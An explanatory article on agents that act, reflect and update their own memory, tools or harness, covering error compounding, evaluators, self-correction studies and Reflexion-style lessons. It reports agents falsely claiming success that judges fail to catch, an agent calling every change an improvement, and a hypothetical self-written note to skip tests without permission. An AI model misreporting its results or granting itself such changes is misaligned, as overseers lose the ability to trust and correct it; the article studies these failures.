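# Agents that act, reflect and update themselves: drift, convergence and the checking of self-updates

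## How the loop works and what it changes

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by acting, looking at what happened and acting again. Most current agents are built around a large language model, and they can spend hours on a software project or a web search without a person choosing the steps. Some also change themselves by writing notes for later runs to read, saving scripts for reuse, editing their own instructions, or producing the data on which a developer trains the next version of the model. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, call an agent self-evolving when its own observations, actions or feedback update something reusable and so change its later behaviour. This includes a program that adds to a set of documents and later reads its own entries, but not one that only looks things up in a fixed set.

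### Model and harness

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, or fragment of text. It produces a reply by drawing one token after another. Its weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine those probabilities. Its context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that it can handle in one call. The model keeps no memory between calls, so in each call it has only its weights and the text that someone puts in the window.

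The terms "policy" and "reward" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. A policy is the rule that turns the agent's current situation into an action, or into probabilities for the possible actions. A reward is a number that scores how well an action or a whole task went.

The boundary between an agent and its environment is partly a matter of choice. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on a family of models from the AI company MiniMax, the policy is the language model alone. The situation is the current content of the context window, an action is one complete output of the model, and everything else is environment. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agent more broadly as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary code that builds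 the prompts, runs the tools and keeps track of the state. The broader definition is more useful for self-updates, because under the narrower one an agent that rewrites its own harness changes only its environment.

### One episode, step by step

For example, a coding agent might maintain a billing program and keep a file of notes about it. A user reports that the program crashes when renewing a subscription bought on 29 February 2024. The harness assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, the notes file and the user's report. The model's reply starts with a thought, which is its reasoning that the crash probably comes from the code that adds a year to a date, so the tests for that code are the place to start. The reply ends with an action, which is a request to run those tests. The harness runs them and appends the observation to the prompt, which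 in this case is test output showing one failure with a line number.

The model receives the longer prompt and produces its next thought, which is that the faulty line adds one to the year and keeps the day, giving 29 February 2025, a date that does not exist. Its next action is to edit the code so that such renewals move to 28 February. The tests run again and a different one fails, because the invoicing module expects 1 March. After another thought and another edit, all the tests pass. The model then writes a message to the user instead of calling a tool, which ends the episode.

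Commercial coding agents work in much the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's Codex. The harness queries the model, executes the tool call it returns, appends the result and queries the model again, until the model replies without a tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each query contains the whole conversation so far, so the prompt keeps growing. Once it passes a threshold, the harness compacts it by replacing the transcript with a shorter list of items. The agent then works from that list, and any detail missing from it is lost unless the agent looks it up again.

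The alternation of thought, action and observation goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a prompting method that made a small formal change to the usual picture of an agent. The agent chooses from *A* ∪ *L*, where *A* is the set of actions that affect the environment and *L* is the set of all possible pieces of text. A thought is a choice from *L*. It only adds to the context that the model reads next, so that *c*(*t*+1) = (*c*(*t*), thought), and does not affect the environment or bring back an observation.

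Yao and colleagues tried this with a fixed model, Google's PaLM-540B, and a handful of worked examples in the prompt. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the model completed 71% of the games with the best prompt that included thoughts and 45% with the best prompt that had only actions. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, its success rate was 40.0% with thoughts and 30.1% without. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from several Wikipedia pages, ReAct scored slightly below plain reasoning without lookups (27.4 against 29.4). But in a hand-labelled sample, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of plain reasoning and none of ReAct's. ReAct also had its own kind of failure, an early example of a loop that settles into a pattern without succeeding, in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions without ever getting out.

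ReAct worked, but the reason is less certain. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks, rather than to the interleaving of reasoning and actions or the content of the thoughts. This is a serious objection to the 2022 results. It applies less to newer models, which learn to alternate reasoning and tool use in training and do not depend on a few well-chosen examples.

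The current form of the idea is interleaved thinking. The model writes reasoning *r*, then an action *a*, receives an observation *o*, and goes on: *r*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, *r*₂, *a*₂, *o*₂ and so forth, with each stretch of reasoning conditioned on everything before it. A harness can break this by stripping out the earlier reasoning and sending back only the actions and observations. Many did so by accident when MiniMax released its M2 model, because a widely used programming interface had no way of returning the reasoning to the model. MiniMax (2025) published scores for both arrangements:

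| Benchmark | Kind of task | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real software | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| Tau^2 | customer service with tools | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp | hard web searches | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA | general assistant questions | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | web research | 72.0 | 66.0 |

The weights are the same in both columns, so a detail of the harness changes the score by up to 23 points. This effect may not fully carry over to other models, because MiniMax trained M2 on transcripts with the reasoning left in, and removing it also gives the model an unfamiliar kind of input. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* lists software engineering among the areas with particularly large gains, but it gained least in the published scores. A plausible reason is that the agent can see the state of a half-finished repair by rereading files and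 test results, while a hunch about where to search next exists only in the transcript.

Everything described so far happens in the inner loop, where the transcript grows but the weights, notes and harness do not change.

### Errors within an episode

A transcript carries forward mistakes as well as insights. Suppose that each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that a single wrong step ruins the task. Then *t* steps all succeed with probability *p*^*t*. For a hundred steps at 99% reliability, this is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange this formula to find the task length *H* that an agent completes with probability *s*: *H* = ln *s* / ln *p*. At 99% reliability per step, the agent has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9%, this rises about tenfold, to 693.

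Real agents violate both assumptions, and the two violations pull in opposite directions.

*p* does not stay constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers, named a word each turn, and asked for a running sum. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half its runs. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong answers into the history at a chosen rate and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so earlier wrong sums did not count against the model. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made. They call this effect self-conditioning, and it also occurred in larger models.

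Models trained to reason before answering did escape it, and their accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may make a model less inclined to continue a text in the style in which it began, or that these models may have approached each turn afresh because they did not see their earlier reasoning. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with MiniMax's result, where discarding the earlier reasoning did harm. The results probably differ because the tasks do. A running sum requires only one number from the past, while a long search requires the earlier hypotheses and dead ends. An agent that keeps its reasoning for such a search also keeps the flawed parts.

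The second assumption, that one error is fatal, is too gloomy. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents operating a desktop computer recovered without help from 659 of 1,202 errors, or 54.8%, and agents on the web from 32.8% of 201. Recovery tends to come quickly: on the desktop, where the agent visibly recognised the error, it had recovered within two further steps in 73.3% of cases. If an agent repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do damage, the chance of failure per step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). With the desktop figure for *r*, a hundred steps at 99% succeed about 64% of the time instead of 37%. (This is a rough illustration, since many of the errors in the study would not have sunk the task anyway.)

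How many of its errors an agent repairs depends heavily on the feedback it gets from the environment. *LH-Bench* (2026) covers 96 runs in which coding agents turned visual designs into working web pages. The agents corrected 70.3% of the 590 errors that occurred across these runs. They recovered from more than 85% of the errors that came with a structured, compiler-style message, but from only 17% of those whose only sign was an ambiguous signal about configuration. The failing test in the billing program, with its line number, is an example of structured feedback.

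An error signal helps only if the agent acts on it. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, the agent recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs. Visible error signals appeared at similar rates in successful and failed runs. But the agent responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. Some of that gap may reflect task difficulty, since an agent has fewer sensible responses available when a task is too hard for it.

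Voting can also correct errors without the model having to notice them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving disks between pegs that takes 2^*D* − 1 moves for *D* disks. Separate calls to the model vote on each move, and the first move to lead every rival by *k* votes wins. If each call is right with probability *p* above one half, and all the wrong calls agree on the same wrong move (the worst case), the right move wins with probability *p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*). For *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 96 million moves. At that rate, the system would solve the twenty-disk puzzle, which takes just over a million moves, without an error about 99% of the time. In the experiment, it completed more than a million steps without a mistake. The method needs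 a task already divided into small steps and errors that are mostly independent, and repairing a billing program doesn't reliably offer either.

None of these mechanisms helps much with a mistake that produces no visible sign. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents add features to the same program in stages, while hidden tests check each stage. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. Visible warnings did not always help either. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with the agent's own tests failing, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or already present. These figures are consistent with the high recovery rates reported elsewhere, because an agent often repairs an error when it runs into the consequences within a step or two, but builds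 on an error from an earlier stage that causes no visible problem.

### What outlasts the episode

Before the coding agent finishes, it adds a note that yearly renewals falling on 29 February move to 1 March. The harness will put that note into the prompt of every later episode, which will change the agent's behaviour without changing the model. This process is the outer loop. If the agent had instead written that *invalid dates* move to 1 March, a later episode about a payment due on 31 April would begin with a bad rule, and that episode's transcript would not show where the rule came from.

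An update belongs to the outer loop if it carries over to the next task, and otherwise to the inner loop. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) includes a memory update in every pass through the loop, directly after the agent perceives the result of its action. If the harness wipes that memory at the end of the task, the update belongs to the inner loop.

Chen and colleagues divide the persistent state, everything that one episode leaves behind in the agent for the next, into four parts:

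*S*(*t*) = (weights, memory, tools and skills, workflow)

Here *t* counts episodes. For the coding agent, memory is the notes file. Tools and skills would include a script it wrote and saved to generate awkward test dates. Workflow covers its standing instructions and the harness code that sets the order of steps, such as running the tests before every final message. The weights change only if someone trains the model further, perhaps on transcripts of the agent's own successful repairs. The billing program also persists, but it is not on the list because it belongs to the environment. The unnoticed errors in *FeatureArc* pass from stage to stage through the environment.

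One turn of the outer loop is then

*S*(*t*+1) = *U*(*S*(*t*), *τ*(*t*), *f*(*t*))

where *τ*(*t*) is the trajectory, the full record of thoughts, actions and observations in the episode, and *f*(*t*) is the feedback on how it went. The update rule *U* hides a good deal, and Chen and colleagues take it apart. Following them, one can separate four operations.

The agent first reads the trajectory and the feedback and proposes one or more candidate changes, such as three possible notes. An evaluator then judges each candidate. Chen and colleagues separate the estimate of how useful a change is from the check on whether the agent has the authority to make it. A note saying "skip the slow payment tests" would save time in almost every episode and look useful by any simple measure, even though no one gave permission for it. The next step is selection, where one option is to change nothing. Finally,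 the harness commits the chosen change by writing it into the state, or holds it in quarantine until someone has looked at it.

Many working agents combine these operations in one step. In Reflexion, a method from 2023, the agent writes itself a short lesson after a failed attempt and reads it on the next, with no separate check of whether the lesson is true. Other systems keep the operations separate. MiniMax had its M2.7 model improve the harness of an internal programming agent for 100 rounds without human help. In each round, the model analysed failures, modified the code and evaluated the change. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports a 30% gain on the company's in-house evaluations, but it is unclear how much of that gain would carry over to other work. One addition to the harness was loop detection, presumably to guard against the kind of repetition that Yao and colleagues had seen in 2022.

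A single application of *U* is easy to inspect, since it may amount to one new line in a file. But the agent applies *U* again after each episode, starting from the previous result, and this raises three questions that can't be answered by inspecting one update. The first is whether the state settles. After five hundred repairs, the notes may have reached a fixed point, a state that *U* maps to itself, or the agent may keep rewriting them indefinitely. Even notes that have stopped changing can be wrong. The second is whether the state drifts. Chen and colleagues point to one way it could. If selection keeps rewarding what worked locally and leaves out constraints that matter elsewhere, the agent accumulates changes whose safety depended on circumstances that no longer hold. The third is whether anyone can establish, by proof or by test, that a change is an improvement before the agent keeps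 it. This matters because deleting a bad note a month later does not remove the other notes the agent has written based on it.

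## How the agent judges its own results

The coding agent's note about 29 February renewals belongs in every later prompt only if the repair behind it was right. The evaluator can be the agent itself, a second model, a set of tests or a measurement of what happens to customers. These differ mainly in the evidence they have.

### Four kinds of evaluator

An agent can judge its own results with very little computation. After trying to fix a bug, for example, it can reread its transcript, including its reasoning, and conclude that the bug is fixed. But if it misunderstood the user's bug report, that conclusion rests on the same misunderstanding.

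A second model that reads the transcript may notice a skipped step because it hasn't spent an hour pursuing one theory of the bug. But it still depends on the transcript, so if the agent writes that customers are now charged correctly, the second model can judge only whether that sounds plausible. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines runs in which an agent claims success although the records show failure. In simulated customer service where only the agent could operate the tools, these false claims made up 45–48% of failures. In a telecom setting where the simulated customer could act too, the figure was 3%. Five judge models detected these cases poorly under five prompting strategies. Given one false success and one other run, the best combination of model and prompting strategy would rank the pair correctly at most 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing.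 The judges relied on confident closing language. A simple detector based on word frequencies reached 83%, so the transcripts contained clues that the judges did not use.

Executable tests check a program's behaviour instead of relying on the agent's description of it. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents keep building on their own code, runs each step's tests in a separate container on a copy of the agent's work. Most of these test sets also recheck behaviour from earlier steps, and one failed check fails the whole step. But tests cover only what someone thought to check. If an invoicing test expects 1 March and the customer's contract specifies 28 February, a program that passes every test will still produce a wrong invoice. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) cites studies that found wrong passes and wrong failures in this kind of grading, as well as a gap between test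 scores and what users wanted.

The agent could measure the outside world by counting disputed invoices after the release. It can't change that count by describing its work favourably. But the count covers only disputed invoices, other events also affect it, and evidence of a leap-day bug may take a year to appear.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank evaluators from most to least reliable: formal proof checkers, tests and other execution feedback, judge models, and a model's own signals, such as its confidence. They observe that self-improvement has gone furthest where the evaluator ranks high, which they describe as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Their ranking has no separate place for measurements of the outside world, whose reliability would depend heavily on what someone chose to measure.

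### Revising without outside evidence

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) made the early case for self-critique. One model writes an answer, writes feedback on it, and revises the answer using the feedback and all earlier drafts, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, scores rose by about 20 points on average. The content of the feedback mattered. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

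Mathematics was the exception, with GPT-4 improving only from 92.9% to 93.1%. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. Gains exceeded 5 points when an outside source flagged the wrong answers, which suggests that the models could often correct errors they couldn't find themselves.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answers with no evidence beyond its own abilities. On a sample of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision and 89.0% after two. On a set of common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Earlier studies, including the one that introduced Reflexion, had reported gains, but their methods used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising.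 With this method, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same common-sense questions rose to 89.7%, because revision could no longer turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Huang and colleagues also questioned one of the Self-Refine results. The task required a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, but the feedback prompt contained a fuller version of this requirement than the original prompt did. When they put the full requirement into the original prompt, the model scored 81.8 without revision and 75.1 with it.

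Newer models do better, but unevenly. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five model setups, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The largest gains came on SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Revision removed about 66% of the errors on average and spoiled at most 2.1% of the answers. On two sets of questions that were harder to answer and to check, it spoiled up to 13.25%. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score dropped from 0.990 to 0.889.

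These gains don't all come from better judgement, since a second pass also gives the model more computation. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with other uses of that computation, such as sampling several answers. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also reports gains from revision with and without outside resources, though the gains were steadier with them.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found a less favourable picture across 29 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 model setups on a yes-or-no reading test, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal inference. Zhang splits the change in accuracy into two parts:

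change = (1 − accuracy) × recovery rate − accuracy × harm rate

The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, on mathematics, and Llama-3.1-70B, on the reading test, both corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The 8B model began at 17.4% accuracy and gained 25.5 points, even though its harm rate was 19.1%. The 70B model had a harm rate of only 5.4% but lost 1.1 points, because it began at about 89% accuracy and so had many more right answers to lose.

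Revision therefore improves a strong model's results only if its harm rate is very low. The model's remaining errors may also be harder to fix. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises work by Li in which weaker models corrected a higher share of their own errors than stronger models, whose errors were deeper.

### The gap between generating and verifying

Self-judgement can improve results if a model recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this into a quantity they call the generation-verification gap. In the simplest case, a generator *f* answers each question many times, a verifier *g* scores the answers, and a filter discards those with low scores. If *J* is the average true quality of a set of answers, then

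gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(answers of *f* that *g* keeps) − *J*(all answers of *f*)

For self-judgement, *f* and *g* are the same model. Suppose it answers correctly 40% of the time and, as verifier, keeps 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 36 right and 12 wrong ones remain. Accuracy rises from 40% to 75%, so the gap is 35 points. If the verifier kept right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, whatever that rate was.

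*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a simpler definition, in which the gap is positive when picking one of several candidate answers gives higher accuracy than generating a single answer. A majority vote counts as picking, so no critique is needed.

Song and colleagues measured the gap on mathematics problems, mostly with 128 answers per question. Almost no verification method gave very small models a positive gap, even when they solved a fair number of problems. For some methods, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement increased with training compute. When the researchers paired different models, the gap grew with the verifier's capability and shrank with the generator's, presumably because a good generator's errors are harder to spot. Most models also showed no gain on factual questions, where a model that lacks a fact has little basis for recognising it.

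These were base models from 2024 and earlier, which had not had the training that turns a model into an assistant. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, argues that for current coding agents, producing a complex solution is no longer difficult, and reliably establishing that it works is now harder. This is consistent with the SAT result, because a logical formula fully defines success, while a request for a good billing system does not.

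### Models that prefer their own answers

A developer might have a fresh copy of the agent's model judge the results. The copy has not seen the earlier reasoning, but it has the same weights and therefore many of the same tendencies.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) measured how much eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, favour their own answers. Each model answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. Because a model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one, the researchers took the average rank that the other seven models gave the answer and subtracted the rank that the model gave it. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The bias ranged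 from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Obvious remedies did little to reduce the bias. It was 1.26 places without a scoring rubric, and naming each answer's author reduced it by only 0.09. The models seem to respond to something in the answers themselves, such as style or formatting. Judges also favoured the two answers from their own model family by 1.27 places, but that figure includes each judge's own answer, so it doesn't show that a sibling model is equally biased.

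Without an independent standard, we can't rule out that some of this is a correct minority opinion. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments that stand in for their true quality. Ansari and colleagues have not finished the physician review that could provide such judgments. In an agent loop, the judge usually compares a new version with an old one, and the same model wrote both. A preference for its own style may then partly cancel out, but a misconception about what the user needs that the judge shares with the writer will not.

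### An experiment with three evaluators

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) kept the agent fixed and changed the evaluator. The agent edited a small web application where visitors sign up for a service, with the goal of increasing sign-ups. A simulator calculated a visitor's chance of signing up from four properties of the application: whether it had a clear call to action, page size, number of steps and text length. It then counted sign-ups in a fixed group of simulated visitors, using the same random numbers throughout a run so that chance could not turn an improvement into a loss. The simulator ran on a separate network, and the researchers confirmed before each run that the agent could not reach it.

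Park and Choi ran three arrangements three times each, with six cycles per run. In each cycle, the agent proposed a change and the evaluator accepted or rejected it. After a rejection, the harness restored the last accepted version and passed the verdict to the agent.

In the first, the harness accepted a change whenever the agent had edited the files and explained why the edit would help. In the second, a stronger model read the agent's summary, the full files, the differences from the current version and its own past verdicts. The model's prompt required evidence, made rejection the default and included a warning that decorative additions can bloat a page and reduce sign-ups. The third accepted a change only if the simulator's count rose.

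| Evaluator | Changes accepted, out of 6 | Accepted changes with no gain or a loss | Best accepted state (sign-ups) | Final state (sign-ups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own verdict | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model as judge | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 2.7 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The figures are averages over three runs, which began at 33.3 sign-ups.

Across the arrangements, the agent called all 54 of its changes improvements, so its verdicts filtered out none of the 56% that gained nothing or lost sign-ups. The final state was 19% below the best one reached. In one run, the agent removed two early steps, rewrote the landing page around a clear call to action and dropped a verification step, which took sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added a line about the service's popularity, an email field and a customer testimonial. All three are common marketing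 advice, but together they reduced sign-ups to 91.

Of the changes the judge accepted, 44% were regressions, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. It accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits that reduced sign-ups by 23, and rejected rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups because it suspected broken links. It could work out the page size from the files, but nothing it read showed how strongly page size affected visitors.

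For a control task, Park and Choi replaced sign-ups with five written requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The files then contained all the evidence, and the judge made no errors. The agent's own verdict still let through useless changes at a rate of 50%, because nothing in that arrangement checked the agent's claims against the list. Park and Choi conclude that the judge had failed on the first task because it lacked information, not ability. The control supports this for their setup, although Advani's results show that judges can also miss evidence in the transcript.

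The measured arrangement may also have had an advantage because its feedback included the sign-up figures. When Park and Choi reran it and gave the agent only the verdict, the final state averaged 110.0 instead of 113.0, so most of the benefit apparently came from blocking bad changes.

This is a pilot with one agent model, one judge model and one open-ended task, so the exact percentages should not carry much weight. The zero in the last row follows from the acceptance rule. The sizes of the other errors depend on the simulator, and if testimonials had attracted its visitors, the agent's verdict would have looked better. Park and Choi answer that most ideas experts find plausible also fail to help when tested on real websites. Unlike real websites, though, their simulator gave immediate results without noise. It also rewarded removing email verification. The judge once rejected that change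 because it would merely add unverified sign-ups, and that decision was arguably closer to what a business would want.

### The arithmetic of a faulty evaluator

Suppose that a share *p* of the proposed changes improve the agent's state by *g* each, and the rest harm it by *l*. The evaluator accepts helpful changes at rate *a* and harmful ones at rate *b*, and a rejected change leaves the state as it was. The expected change per cycle is

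*p*·*a*·*g* − (1 − *p*)·*b*·*l*

If 40% of proposed updates are good (*p* = 0.4) and a good update gains as much as a bad one loses (*g* = *l* = 1), accepting every proposal gives an average change of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per cycle. With the same proposals, an evaluator that accepts 90% of good updates and 20% of bad ones (*a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.2) gives 0.36 − 0.12 = +0.24. A perfect evaluator would give +0.4.

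Park and Choi's judge had *a* = 0.63 and *b* = 0.40, and about 44% of the changes helped. If gains and losses were equal in size, using this judge would give an expected change of about +0.05 per cycle, compared with −0.12 for accepting every change and +0.44 for a perfect evaluator. Their runs still ended well above the starting point under every arrangement, because the early gains were much larger than the later losses. In the run that climbed to 104, the three gains averaged about 24 sign-ups and the three losses about 4.

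Setting the formula to zero gives the share of helpful proposals at which the loop breaks even:

*p** = *b*·*l* / (*a*·*g* + *b*·*l*)

With equal gains and losses, the break-even value of *p* is 50% for accepting everything, 39% for Park and Choi's judge and 18% for the evaluator with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2. An agent tends to use up the easy improvements first, so *p* is likely to fall as the loop continues. An evaluator that helped in the first ten cycles can therefore do harm in the next hundred, even if it stays just as accurate.

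This can happen even when the generation-verification gap is positive. If only 30% of proposals help, 40% of the changes Park and Choi's judge accepts are helpful, so the gap is positive. But the other 60% do harm, and the expected change is −0.09 per cycle. A verifier somewhat better than chance is useful when a model picks the best of several answers, because the model has to give an answer anyway. But an agent considering a self-update can keep what it has, so an accepted change has to be better than no change.

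With a stricter evaluator, the agent improves more slowly at first but is less prone to getting worse later. If *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.05, it gains only 0.17 per cycle at *p* = 0.4, compared with 0.24 under the more lenient evaluator. At *p* = 0.1 it roughly breaks even, while under the lenient evaluator it loses 0.09 per cycle.

The formula assumes that the cycles are independent, which is optimistic because the agent carries its updates from one cycle into the next. If the evaluator wrongly accepts the note about renewals, *p* may fall for every later proposal that relies on that note.

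## How agents write lessons into memory

An agent with fixed weights can still learn from the notes it stores, but a lesson changes the agent's behaviour only if it is in the context window during a relevant episode and the model acts on it.

### The path of one lesson

An agent carries a lesson from one episode to another in five steps: it records the episode, extracts a lesson, merges it with what is already stored, retrieves it later and inserts it into the prompt. The coding agent's leap-day repair shows what can be lost at each step. A complete lesson from that repair would contain the rule (move the renewal to 1 March), the cases it covers (yearly renewals in years without a 29 February) and the reason (the invoicing module expects that date).

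The harness first records the episode. If it compacted the transcript during the episode, the record may omit the failed invoicing test and keep only the final edit.

A model, usually the agent's own, then reads the record and draws a lesson from it. The model may widen the lesson to cover all invalid dates, or leave out the reason for it. Without the reason, a later reader can't tell that the lesson stops applying when someone changes the invoicing module.

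The agent then merges the new note into its memory file. Suppose the file already has a rule that monthly payments due on the 31st move to the last day of a shorter month. Appending the new note preserves both rules, but the file grows with every episode. If the model rewrites the file instead, it may combine them into advice to "adjust dates that don't exist", which covers both cases but doesn't specify which date to use in either.

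The harness can put a short memory file into every prompt, but it has to search a large one for the relevant notes. It usually does this by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If a user reports only that some invoices arrive a day late, the search may miss a relevant note about renewals in February.

Finally, the harness inserts what it found into the prompt, where the model may still overlook it. If each of the five steps kept a lesson intact 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 59% of lessons would survive (0.9^5), and the agent would get no error message about the rest.

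### Reflexion

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, gave this process an early and influential form. They divided the work among three roles. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model explains in words what to do differently. The actor and the self-reflection model are language models, while the evaluator can also be a test or a simple rule. The algorithm runs as follows:

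1. Start with an empty memory, *mem*, and set the trial number *t* to 0.
2. The actor attempts the task with *mem* in its prompt, producing a trajectory *τ*(*t*).
3. The evaluator computes a score, *r*(*t*) = *M*ₑ(*τ*(*t*)).
4. If the evaluator accepts the attempt, stop.
5. Otherwise, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and *mem*, and writes a short lesson, *sr*(*t*).
6. Append *sr*(*t*) to *mem*. If *mem* now holds more than Ω lessons, drop the oldest.
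7. Reset the environment, add 1 to *t* and return to line 2.

Ω was usually between 1 and 3, because the models of the time had small context windows. Line 5 is the most important step. A score of "fail" doesn't show what went wrong, so the self-reflection model has to identify which step caused the failure.

The agent doesn't always diagnose its failures correctly. In one run of the household game ALFWorld, it had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. Both were on desk 1, but the agent picked up the mug, walked to desk 2 and tried to use the lamp from there. In its reflection, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second trial, it went to desk 1, took the mug first and then switched on the lamp, which completed the task. The diagnosis was wrong, but the agent could still succeed because the reflection also gave the lamp's location,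 which would be no use in another room.

Reflexion completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 trials. The same agent without reflections also got repeated attempts but stopped improving after six or seven. The evaluator was a crude rule that flagged an attempt when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. On HotPotQA questions, written reflections added 8 points beyond the gain from showing the agent its previous transcript. The evaluator in that experiment knew the correct answers, an advantage that Huang and colleagues later criticised.

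For programming, the agent wrote its own tests and ran them. On 50 hard problems in the language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% without Reflexion and 68% with it. Without the tests, the score fell to 52%, because the agent couldn't tell when its program was correct and kept editing it. With tests but no written reflections, the score was 60%, the same as GPT-4 alone. Tests that missed errors also lowered the score. On one set of Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed the agent's tests were wrong, and Reflexion scored 77.1%, against 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. On another set, only 1.4% of the programs that passed were wrong, and Reflexion raised the score from 80.1% to 91.0%.

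Shinn and colleagues also tested their agent in WebShop, a simulated shop, but stopped after four trials because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't helpful. A shopping search that returns the wrong products gives little indication of what to try next. The design is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that stores three lessons and discards the oldest first.

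### Skills, workflows and failures

Reflexion carries lessons between attempts at the same task. Several later designs try to make those lessons useful for other tasks, mainly by changing what the agent extracts.

Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, stores programs. The model writes code for a goal such as crafting a pickaxe, runs it in the game and revises it in response to errors. When another call to the model judges that the goal has been met, the harness adds the program to a skill library, with a description used to find it later. New programs can call old ones, so complicated skills build on simple ones. A program keeps exact details that a written lesson might leave vague. But if the coding agent stored its date rule as a function, a mistake in that function would affect every program that called it.

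*Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) extracts routines from an agent's past episodes on websites, strips out the particulars, and adds the resulting templates to the agent's prompt. For the billing program, a template might be to find the date function, run its tests, make the change and then run the invoicing tests. This would help with many date bugs but would leave out specifics such as 1 March. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) points out that such a memory stays compact because it grows with the variety of routines, not the number of episodes.

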